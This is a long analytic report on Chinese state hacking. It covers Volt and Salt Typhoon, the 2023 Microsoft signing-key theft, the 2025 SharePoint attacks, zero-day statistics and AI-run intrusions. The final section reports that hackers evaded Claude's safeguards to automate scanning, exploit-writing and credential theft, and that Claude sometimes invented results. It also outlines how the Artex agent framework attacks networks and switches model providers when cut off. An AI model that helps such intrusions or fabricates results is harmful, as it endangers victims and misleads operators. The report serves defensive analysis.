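Microsoft first described Volt Typhoon publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies reported that the group had compromised American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days, but the five-year figure comes from the most extreme Volt Typhoon cases and doesn't show how long a typical one lasted.

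The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. They reasoned that neither the choice of targets nor the hackers' behaviour fitted ordinary espionage. This inference about intent is plausible, since a water company has few secrets that would justify years of effort. But access to a utility's office computers does not necessarily allow hackers to stop its pumps, which normally run on separate control systems. Nobody has publicly shown that Volt Typhoon could have caused the disruption it seems to have been planning.

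Volt Typhoon entered mainly through edge devices, often using published flaws, although the agencies said it also used zero-days. Once inside, it relied on stolen administrator passwords and tools that come with the operating system. Security software mostly looks for malicious programs, and Volt Typhoon used very few. A small utility would need someone to notice unusual activity on a genuine administrator account, and many small utilities have nobody assigned to do that.

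### American defences since 2025

Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon did most of their known damage before 2025, so the cuts that followed cannot explain it. The cuts do affect how well the United States could respond to the next campaign.

CISA has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut about 867 more positions and $385 million. Senator Elissa Slotkin objected that the cuts would affect programmes that warn states and utilities of threats. She said that in July 2026 CISA had found a threat to water systems and briefed the states about it.

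The administration responds that CISA should concentrate on its core work of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. There is some evidence of a partial reversal. *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the agency was preparing to hire hundreds of people.

The agency has had no confirmed director since Easterly left. The White House withdrew its first nominee, Sean Plankey, in April 2026 and nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, on 9 November, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio said he did not necessarily believe that more money meant more security. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* reports that he promised to evaluate the agency's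 resources but did not commit to hiring more staff. Two senators, one from each party, now plan to hold up his nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

The loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board may matter more for understanding what happened. The board brought together officials and outside experts to investigate major intrusions, and in 2024 it published a report on a Chinese intrusion at Microsoft. It was investigating Salt Typhoon, including how the hackers had got in, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025. The department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources and put national security first. Seven months later, the agencies still described how the hackers had got in as a critical gap in their knowledge.

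The rules for telephone companies have also become looser. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, ruled that existing wiretap law obliged carriers to secure their networks, and it proposed more detailed requirements. Later that year its new chairman, Brendan Carr, planned a vote to roll back some of the provisions (Nextgov/FCW, *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report*, 2025). The commission approved the change by two votes to one on 20 November. Carr argued that the earlier ruling was unlawful and ineffective, and that carriers had already agreed to strengthen their defences voluntarily.

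It is unclear how much protection this removed. The Democratic senators Wyden and Warner had asked the government to encourage the FCC to "maintain mandatory minimum cybersecurity standards". Yet earlier in 2025, Wyden had complained in his office's *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee* that no such minimum existed. The likely explanation is that the January ruling created a general duty, while the specific requirements were still only a proposal.

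Wyden also blames official secrecy. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but the agency withheld it for four years. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission it, told Bloomberg that his superiors feared publication would damage relations with the industry. CISA argued in court that the report made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. Wyden says earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

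The evidence does not fully support this claim. The report deals largely with SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to direct calls and messages to one another. Two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers did not use SS7 to get into American networks, although one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance, according to Claims Journal. Broad standards for patching and passwords might have helped, but repairing SS7 alone would not have kept the hackers out. The industry's trade group, CTIA, responds that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7, but the report also covers a newer protocol called Diameter, according to EPIC, the privacy group that obtained the report through a lawsuit.

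### Both campaigns on the five measures

T-Mobile has its own column because its result was so different from the other carriers'.

| | Salt Typhoon, other carriers | Salt Typhoon, T-Mobile | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Routers and other edge devices where known; often unknown | Another carrier's router | Mainly edge devices |
| Fix available | Yes, for the flaws that investigators identified | Not public | Often, but also some zero-days |
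| Time inside | Months or more; campaign active since at least 2021 | Apparently short | At least five years in some networks |
| Discovered by | Partly the government | Its own engineers | Microsoft and government agencies, at least in part |
| Removed | AT&T says so; no public proof | Yes, by its own account | Unclear |

Volt Typhoon may well still have access to critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reports that CISA's strategy of October 2026 still calls for eliminating adversaries' footholds there, which suggests that officials think some remain.

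Chinese hackers got ahead of Western defences in telephone and utility networks for long periods. Much of their success came from neglected equipment, and the rest from their skill at avoiding detection once inside.

A well-funded software company can defend itself more easily than a telephone company can, so the two campaigns do not give a failure rate that applies to it. A telephone company has to connect its network to rivals, foreign carriers and millions of customers, maintain wiretap systems that are an obvious target, and keep old equipment running if people rely on it. A software company can replace an old router in an afternoon, keep its most valuable files on relatively few machines and limit what leaves them. If it does these things, it is safer than the carriers' record suggests.

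The telephone intrusions probably show less than the best that Chinese hackers can do, however, because the password "cisco" was sometimes enough to get in. A company that fixed every published flaw would have blocked the methods that investigators saw here, but it would still face whatever methods the hackers were saving for harder targets.

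## The stolen Microsoft signing key and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft ought to be a much harder target than a telephone company, but Chinese hackers have breached its security in two different ways. In 2023 they used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. In July 2025 they broke into servers that Microsoft's customers ran themselves, through flaws that the company's first patch had not properly fixed. The 2023 theft is the closest parallel to the theft of an AI model, because Microsoft failed to protect a small, very valuable secret.

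### How one key opened so many mailboxes

When a user logs in to an online mail service, the provider's identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user. It signs the token with a secret number called a signing key. Any mail server can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone who has the signing key can produce a valid signature. If the signature is valid, the server opens the mailbox without asking for the password.

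Someone who steals the signing key can therefore make a token in any user's name. A group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this in May and June 2023, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Several of the board's sources linked the group to the Chinese state.

The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended it only for personal accounts such as Hotmail. Companies and government departments have accounts in a separate system with its own keys. At customers' request, Microsoft created a single place where software could look up the public keys of both systems, but it didn't properly update the code that checks tokens. As a result, Exchange Online, its mail service for organisations, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key. The stolen key and this flaw together gave the hackers access to practically any Exchange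 Online mailbox.

The hackers opened very few of the accounts they could have reached. Microsoft counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of those personal accounts in the United States. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks they chose their targets carefully to reduce the risk of discovery, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how much they could have taken.

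### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to the department's email. The next day, an alert they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert, which compared the programs opening mailboxes with those that normally did so, had produced false alarms before. This activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

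The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had paid for one, and few organisations that had the log studied it closely. CISA later reproduced the hackers' method and concluded that they could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the log. Other victims could therefore have detected the hackers with the log and someone to analyse it.

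Microsoft was slower to understand what was happening. It first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device, and took about ten days to discover the forged tokens. It had disabled the key by the end of June. Almost at once, it saw the hackers using fraudulent emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, a good sign that they had lost their access.

Warning the victims went less well. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's message looked fraudulent, so he changed his password without using the link in it. The FBI told him what had happened a month later.

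The State Department's defences worked, and Microsoft removed the hackers once it understood the problem. The hackers had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks, which is short for espionage. Microsoft kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the hackers may have started earlier than the published date. But Microsoft had failed to notice the loss of the key, which may have happened two years earlier.

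### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider who copied the key when it was created to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

Microsoft had earlier given the public a different explanation, which it called the most probable one. In September 2023 it wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, including the key. Staff had then moved this crash dump to the ordinary corporate network, where the hackers had access to an engineer's account. Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted the error to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but did not correct the public account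 until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The hackers' access to the engineer's account is better established. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without detecting the compromise. The hackers captured a login token and used it to pose as the engineer on Microsoft's network between April and August 2021. They looked for documents about how Microsoft identifies its users. Microsoft suspects this intrusion is connected to the stolen key, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion into its network by this group, but it has no direct evidence.

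As the board pointed out, a company that does not know how it lost a secret cannot be sure it has fixed the weakness that exposed it. The board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

Microsoft discovered the theft only because the hackers used the key on Microsoft's own service, and it could end their access by disabling the key. An AI developer could not rely on either, because thieves could run a copied model on their own computers, where the developer would not see it and could not switch it off. But the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a signing key fits on a sheet of paper, so the developer has a better chance of noticing the theft while it is happening.

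### Why the board called the intrusion preventable

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred", partly because the key was so old. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The system for organisations replaced its keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After manual replacement led to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert for keys that were too old. If Microsoft had retired the key as planned, it would have been useless to the hackers by 2023.

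The flaw in the token checks made the damage much worse. If Exchange Online had rejected consumer keys, the hackers could have read personal accounts but not the mail of the State Department or any other organisation.

Microsoft's competitors also had protections that it lacked. Google keeps a record of the tokens it issues wherever it can, so that a forged token won't match any record. Amazon gives each customer's users separate keys, and each signature authorises only one action. Oracle requires a separate pair of keys for each customer. The board learned about these measures from the companies, so they may work less well in practice than described. But each measure the board recommended was in use at one or more large providers, which makes it hard to argue that the measures were impractical.

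Microsoft also had reason to expect this kind of attack. Google linked Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Those hackers had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their keys. Google rebuilt its identity system after the 2009 campaign.

The board's case is stronger on the key's use than on its theft, because nobody knows how the key was stolen and so nobody can say which precaution would have prevented it. Replacing the keys every month might not have prevented the theft, but the hackers would have had to steal a new key each month to keep their access.

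The hackers were skilled, even though Microsoft had made mistakes. The FBI and CISA considered the operation highly sophisticated, particularly in the hackers' knowledge of login systems. They found, possibly by trial and error, a flaw in Microsoft's checks that the company had missed, which took more skill than logging in to a router with an easily guessed password.

A group that the US government attributes to Russian intelligence also got into Microsoft. The company disclosed in January 2024 that the group had accessed sensitive corporate email accounts, and later said that it had also reached some source code and internal systems. The breach supports the board's criticism of Microsoft, but it makes the key theft weaker evidence that China in particular has moved ahead of Western defences.

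### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. It can run in Microsoft's cloud or on a customer's own servers, and the 2025 attacks affected only the versions on customers' servers. The main dates come from Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025) and Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

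| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A participant demonstrates a SharePoint flaw at a hacking contest |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft notifies security firms in its partner programme |
| 7 July | Earliest known attempts to use the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft publishes its first patch |
| 18 July | One group begins deploying ransomware |
| 19 July | Microsoft warns of active attacks |
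| 19–20 July | Hackers target about 100 organisations over one weekend |
| 20 July | Microsoft begins issuing new patches |

The attacks became widespread within about twelve days of the first patch, and installing that patch was not enough to stop them. The patch was meant to filter out harmful web addresses, but an extra slash in the address bypassed the filter, according to heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint*. *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* (Pearson, 2025) reports that a Microsoft spokesman confirmed the first solution had not worked.

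heise online questions whether these were really zero-days, because the attackers may have been using the old flaws with a small change to defeat the patch. This affects how analysts count the flaws but matters little to the victims. A customer who installed the July patch on the first day was still vulnerable until Microsoft issued a better one. The carriers in the Salt Typhoon case had years to fix some of their routers, so they deserve much more of the blame.

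Once inside, the hackers uploaded a small script that sent them the server's machine keys. As in 2023, they were after keys that would let them pass for someone the system trusted. SharePoint uses machine keys to recognise data it has produced, so a hacker who has them can get back in even after the owner installs the patch. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the keys and restart the web software as well as installing the patch.

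The reported victims included American federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that Eye Security, which first noticed the attacks, counted more than 400 compromised systems in four waves. The earlier figure of about 100 is consistent with this because it counted organisations targeted in one weekend.

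Chinese state hackers carried out only some of the SharePoint attacks. Microsoft identified two of the groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state actors. It judged with moderate confidence that the third, Storm-2603, was based in China, but found no links to other known Chinese groups and could not determine its aims. This was the group that deployed ransomware, which is unusual for spies. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told CyberScoop that at least one of the early attackers was connected to China and that several others had since joined in. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how many of the 400 systems Chinese state hackers entered.

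### The suspected leak

Microsoft runs a programme that gives security firms early details of flaws in its products, so they can prepare protection for their customers. About 100 firms take part, around a dozen of them Chinese. The last of Microsoft's three notices about SharePoint went out on 7 July, the day of the earliest known attacks and a day before the patch. Microsoft therefore investigated whether one of its partners had leaked the details.

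The timing is suspicious, and there is a precedent: in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech, for disclosing code that showed how to exploit a flaw, Red Hot Cyber reports. Another partner, Qi An Xin, owns 13% of the hacking contractor i-Soon, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Microsoft says that Linen Typhoon has historically relied on existing exploits, so its early use of a new flaw suggests that someone else may have supplied the exploit.

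But none of this shows that a partner leaked the flaws. People outside Microsoft had known about at least one of them since the contest in May, and a Chinese researcher could have found it independently. A leak could also have come from a partner outside China or from Microsoft. Qi An Xin's shareholding is a reason to watch the company, but not evidence that it passed on these flaws. ProPublica raised a separate concern about Microsoft's use of support engineers in China, which led the US defence secretary to review such arrangements. The review is sensible, but the use of these engineers does not explain how the hackers learned of the flaws.

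In July 2025 Microsoft restricted the programme for firms in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as Claims Journal reported. These firms now receive a general written description of a flaw when the patch comes out, instead of code that demonstrates the flaw, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. The restriction is a reasonable precaution whether or not anyone leaked the SharePoint details. It also weakens China's own defences, because Chinese security firms have less time to protect customers who use Microsoft products.

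### Where Chinese hackers get software flaws

In 2021, the Chinese internet regulator and two ministries introduced the reporting requirement that worried Microsoft. Firms must report a software flaw to the government within 48 hours, and the MSS has access to the reports. Patches usually take much longer than that. If a Chinese firm had found the SharePoint flaw in late May and reported it on time, the MSS would have had at least five weeks before Microsoft's first patch and another twelve days before a better one.

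The MSS may not use every report it sees. Many flaws are of little use to spies, and some firms may report late or leave out useful details. The rules can also help Chinese defenders, since the government learns early which products need attention. But a state that runs both defence and espionage can choose which comes first, and it has a reason to delay disclosing a flaw while its spies can use it.

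Hacking contests are another source of unpublished flaws. Contestants win prizes for using such flaws to break into widely used products, and the organisers of the big international contests report the flaws to the products' makers. Since 2018, official pressure has largely stopped Chinese researchers from competing abroad, and contests inside China have replaced the foreign ones. The state can learn of flaws shown at a Chinese contest before the makers do.

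Private contractors such as i-Soon, whose leaked files give a detailed view of the trade, also supply tools and access. John Hultquist of Google told Cybersecurity Dive that China's system for developing zero-days includes industry, universities and government. The MIVD writes that a large network of Chinese companies and research institutions provides the state with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software.

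The PLA looks for flaws too. The MIVD saw parts of one PLA unit competing over the same type of edge device, which suggests that the PLA has enough skilled people to put more than one team on the same product. Competition may also make the teams work faster, but it could equally be wasteful, because two teams may spend months finding the same flaw. This competition is also hard to reconcile with Costello's view that reforms replaced the old duplication with central control. The MIVD does not say how many flaws the teams found, so its observation is better evidence of the PLA's effort than of its results.

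Chinese hackers may also find zero-days by stealing source code from the companies they breach. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-days in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes a campaign in which Chinese hackers used the BRICKSTORM malware to go after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. With a product's source code, hackers can find flaws much more easily and then use them against the company's customers. Google presents this as a possible new pattern and does not claim to have traced a particular zero-day to stolen code.

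Chinese groups also seem to pass exploits among themselves faster than before. Charrier and colleagues infer this from the shrinking time between a flaw's publication and its use by several seemingly separate groups. The SharePoint attacks appear to fit this pattern, since two state groups used the same flaws at about the same time.

### What zero-day counts can show

Google's latest totals include zero-days that both states and criminals used.

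| Google's count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Chinese groups used more zero-days in 2025 than any other state's groups. They used twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than in 2023, so these three years show no steady rise.

The Chinese share of zero-days depends heavily on which total is used. Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Of those 42, 15 went to state espionage groups in China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. Chinese groups account for about two thirds of the zero-days attributed to state groups, a quarter of all those attributed, and a ninth of the total. Attributing the other 48 could change any of these rankings.

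Even the figure of ten is in some doubt. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* gives seven zero-days for China, most likely because it includes only firm attributions, whereas Google's "at least 10" also includes probable ones.

North Korea's record shows that these counts are a poor measure of skill. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024, the same number as to Chinese groups, and none in 2025. North Korean hackers probably didn't match China's skill in 2024 and then lose it within a year. They may have changed their methods, or Google may have missed what they did.

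The counts could be too low for China in particular, because Chinese groups favour edge devices, where intrusions are hard to detect. Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 edge-device zero-days in 2025 is probably an underestimate for this reason. On the other hand, security firms have studied Chinese groups for many years and may recognise them more readily than other groups.

Zero-days used by American hackers are even harder to count. Google, an American company, presumably sees much less of what happens on Chinese networks, and Yoffe and colleagues found that Western firms have become more reluctant to report on Western operations. A low American total would therefore be weak evidence that the United States used few zero-days.

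Western states also buy and keep flaws. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use, and the number they keep is secret. Governments can also buy access to zero-days from commercial surveillance companies. Google attributed 18 of the 2025 zero-days to these companies and their customers, more than to state espionage groups. A government that buys from such a company may not appear in a count of zero-days by country.

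China stands out for its legal duty to report flaws and for the number of firms and institutions the state can draw on. These probably give its hackers a large and regular supply of flaws. The published counts are consistent with the MIVD's judgement that China has reached parity with the United States, but also with a clear lead for either country.

### Microsoft's reforms

After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft fixed the token flaw, issued new signing keys from infrastructure it considered safer, and improved its monitoring of the identity system. In November 2023 it announced a broader security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. The US Cyber Safety Review Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive to oversee such work directly, and suggested that the company consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements.

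By the time of the board's report, Microsoft had also stopped limiting detailed security logs to customers who paid extra. This was probably one of the more useful changes, because it gives more customers a chance to notice an intrusion like the one only the State Department noticed in 2023.

Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, praised Microsoft's "significant effort" to replace outdated technology and strengthen its basic security. As a member of the board, he had good access to the facts, but he was writing in April 2024, only five months after the initiative began, when effort was easier to observe than results.

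The failed SharePoint patch came 20 months into the initiative and counts against it. In August 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) warned that hackers were exploiting two more flaws, one of them caused by weak authentication. The alert does not attribute the attacks to China. These problems suggest that Microsoft still struggles to secure software that customers install themselves, but they provide little evidence about the identity system that failed in 2023.

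Outsiders cannot run the most relevant test, which is whether hackers with access to an engineer's account could still obtain a working signing key. As a partial substitute, the board proposed that CISA check each year which of the recommended protections the big cloud companies had adopted and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer.

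## Intrusions run largely by AI: the 2025 Claude campaign and the 2026 Artex breaches

The SharePoint attacks became widespread within about twelve days of Microsoft's first patch. Since then, Chinese hackers have begun to use AI agents for much of this kind of work. These are language models that are given a goal and software tools and work out the steps themselves. In September 2025 one group used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, against about 30 organisations. In autumn 2026 several groups used Artex, a free tool written by a Chinese engineer, against hundreds more.

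### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code, in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic published its findings in November and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The targets were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

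The hackers evaded Claude's safeguards and had it scan networks, write exploit code, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that up to four of the attacks succeeded and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said people intervened only at a few critical points, to approve the next step or to ask Claude whether it was sure. Claude sometimes invented results, including passwords.

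If the 80% to 90% referred to working time, one hacker could handle five to ten times as many targets. But the figure may refer to tasks rather than hours, and the tasks left to people were the ones that needed judgement. Checking invented results also takes time, so the real gain was probably smaller, though still large.

Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, praised the company's openness but asked how it had discovered the attack, how it had identified the group as Chinese-backed, and who the targets were. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted at the time that no independent agency had confirmed the attribution. The Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Anthropic said it had high confidence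 in the attribution, based on the digital infrastructure the hackers used and other clues.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI agents and argues that defenders need them, but it was admitting that hackers had misused its own product. Its description of what Claude did is fairly credible because it could observe the model at work. The attribution is harder to assess without knowing what the other clues were.

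The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* noted that the campaign was modest. At most four of about 30 attempts succeeded, which does not suggest exceptional hacking. But a failed attempt takes the hackers much less effort when a model has done most of the work, so they can tolerate a low success rate.

### A testing tool that hackers adopted

Artex automates penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and hackers were abusing it by August.

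Artex has no AI model of its own. The operator connects it to one or more outside models and gives it a target and a goal. A planning agent breaks the goal into short tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary testing tools. The workers record what they find in a shared database, which the planner checks before assigning more tasks. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, says this cycle continues until the agents reach the goal or a set limit. Artex can also switch to another model provider when one cuts it off for heavy use.

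The developer removed the code on 8 October, saying it was only for authorised testing and denying responsibility for the attacks. The removal had little effect because other people had already copied the code. In November a Chinese security company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of Artex and began selling a version of it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not linked ThreatBook to the attacks.

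On 21 October, Microsoft published the first major warning about Chinese use of Artex. Microsoft described attacks by Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, on hundreds of organisations. The group had broken into a backup service run by the American software company ConnectWise and then used Artex to try to log in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the group's targeting failed, but that it gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". In several cases this took less than three hours.

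The FBI later wrote that the ConnectWise break-in "enabled access" to the 2,250 customers. Microsoft's wording is more reliable because Microsoft runs the login system and could see which attempts worked, though it did not publish how many did.

The American security firm CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) eight days after Microsoft's warning. The firm had found a single Artex installation that attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. It linked the installation to Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group active since 2021. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

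It is much less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the hackers were active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5%, based on the confirmed minimum of nine, to about 70%, based on the estimate of 140.

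In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory containing login keys, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Nobody had replaced the keys, so the agents could forge an administrator's login token and read mailboxes. Storm-0558 had done something similar with Microsoft's signing key. The case supports Beecroft's point that stolen data can become valuable later, since agents can search old material for keys that still work.

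### The suspected breaches of American government systems

On 13 November the FBI warned that various hackers were using Artex against government, finance, defence, energy and other sectors. On 25 November Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it, including Salt Typhoon. This shows that Salt Typhoon has the tool, but not that the group used it in any particular breach.

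CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, reports that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. CISA did not name the organisations or blame any country. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches.

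The *New York Times* had already reported on 24 November that hackers had allegedly used Artex against the CIA and two other intelligence bodies. On 4 December it reported that American officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China. India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* summarises the second article and lists three targets:

- a platform that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse publicly available information
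- the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a national police database
- systems at the Department of Agriculture

The platform the CIA used was unclassified. Dnews' *NYT*, a Greek account of the same article, calls the networks secret, but the more detailed reports do not support this. Investigators do not yet know whether the hackers reached sensitive information or only probed the systems. The officials thought the breaches might be shallow. No agency has publicly blamed China.

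Dnews reports that the use of Artex was one of the early clues pointing to China. The clue is weak because anyone can download the tool, and Microsoft has seen North Korean and criminal groups use it. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that in November the security firm Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an Artex control panel, and tied several of the users to ordinary financial crime. CrowdStrike thinks an individual in China, rather than a state group, probably carried out the attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which personal information on about 67,000 people was lost. The officials may have better evidence that they have not published.

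Officials and outside experts found it unusual for several breaches to be reported at once, and thought AI was making entry easier. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the *Times* that China's security services are often among the first to adopt a better hacking tool, which makes the suspicion plausible. President Trump dismissed the matter, saying that both countries spy on each other and that he thinks the United States does it better (Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* quotes him). Even if he is right, American skill at hacking does not make American networks secure.

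| Case | Reported targets | Reported success | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | Up to four | State-sponsored, according to Anthropic |
| Storm-0940, autumn 2026 | Hundreds of organisations | "Many"; no number published | State-aligned, according to Microsoft |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | More than 200 organisations | Nine confirmed, perhaps about 140 | Linked to China, according to CrowdStrike |
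| US agencies, late 2026 | At least three systems | Depth unknown | Suspected by unnamed officials |

### More targets and less time

These tools let hackers attack more organisations and try more ways into each. CISA writes that the tools do not change hackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit.

A person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, according to Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, whereas the Artex agents sometimes issued more than 1,500. The agents were not proportionally more effective, because they try many things that a good hacker would know to be useless. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. But agents can pursue several routes at once and switch when one fails. CrowdStrike concluded that this probably lets a single operator apply more techniques to more targets than they could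 manually (National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes the passage).

AI agents remove some of the protection that organisations once had from seeming too unimportant to attack. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled hackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everybody else faced only crude automated scans. Agents cost little enough to run that attackers can use them to examine an obscure company's forgotten websites and old code in detail. The FBI considers Artex particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals, from which hackers can move on to a more valuable network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

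Agents also save time after a break-in. In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, Chinese-speaking hackers broke in manually, explored for about a day and then waited two weeks. Once they installed an AI-controlled program, they needed three to four days to take over the accounts that administer the whole network. The security firm Kaspersky, which investigated the campaign, did not link the hackers to any known group.

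Some thefts are much faster. Microsoft described an agent that searched public code for exposed credentials and was taking data from a victim's cloud key store five minutes after it started. A company that discovered intruders within an hour would be far faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but still too late to stop that theft.

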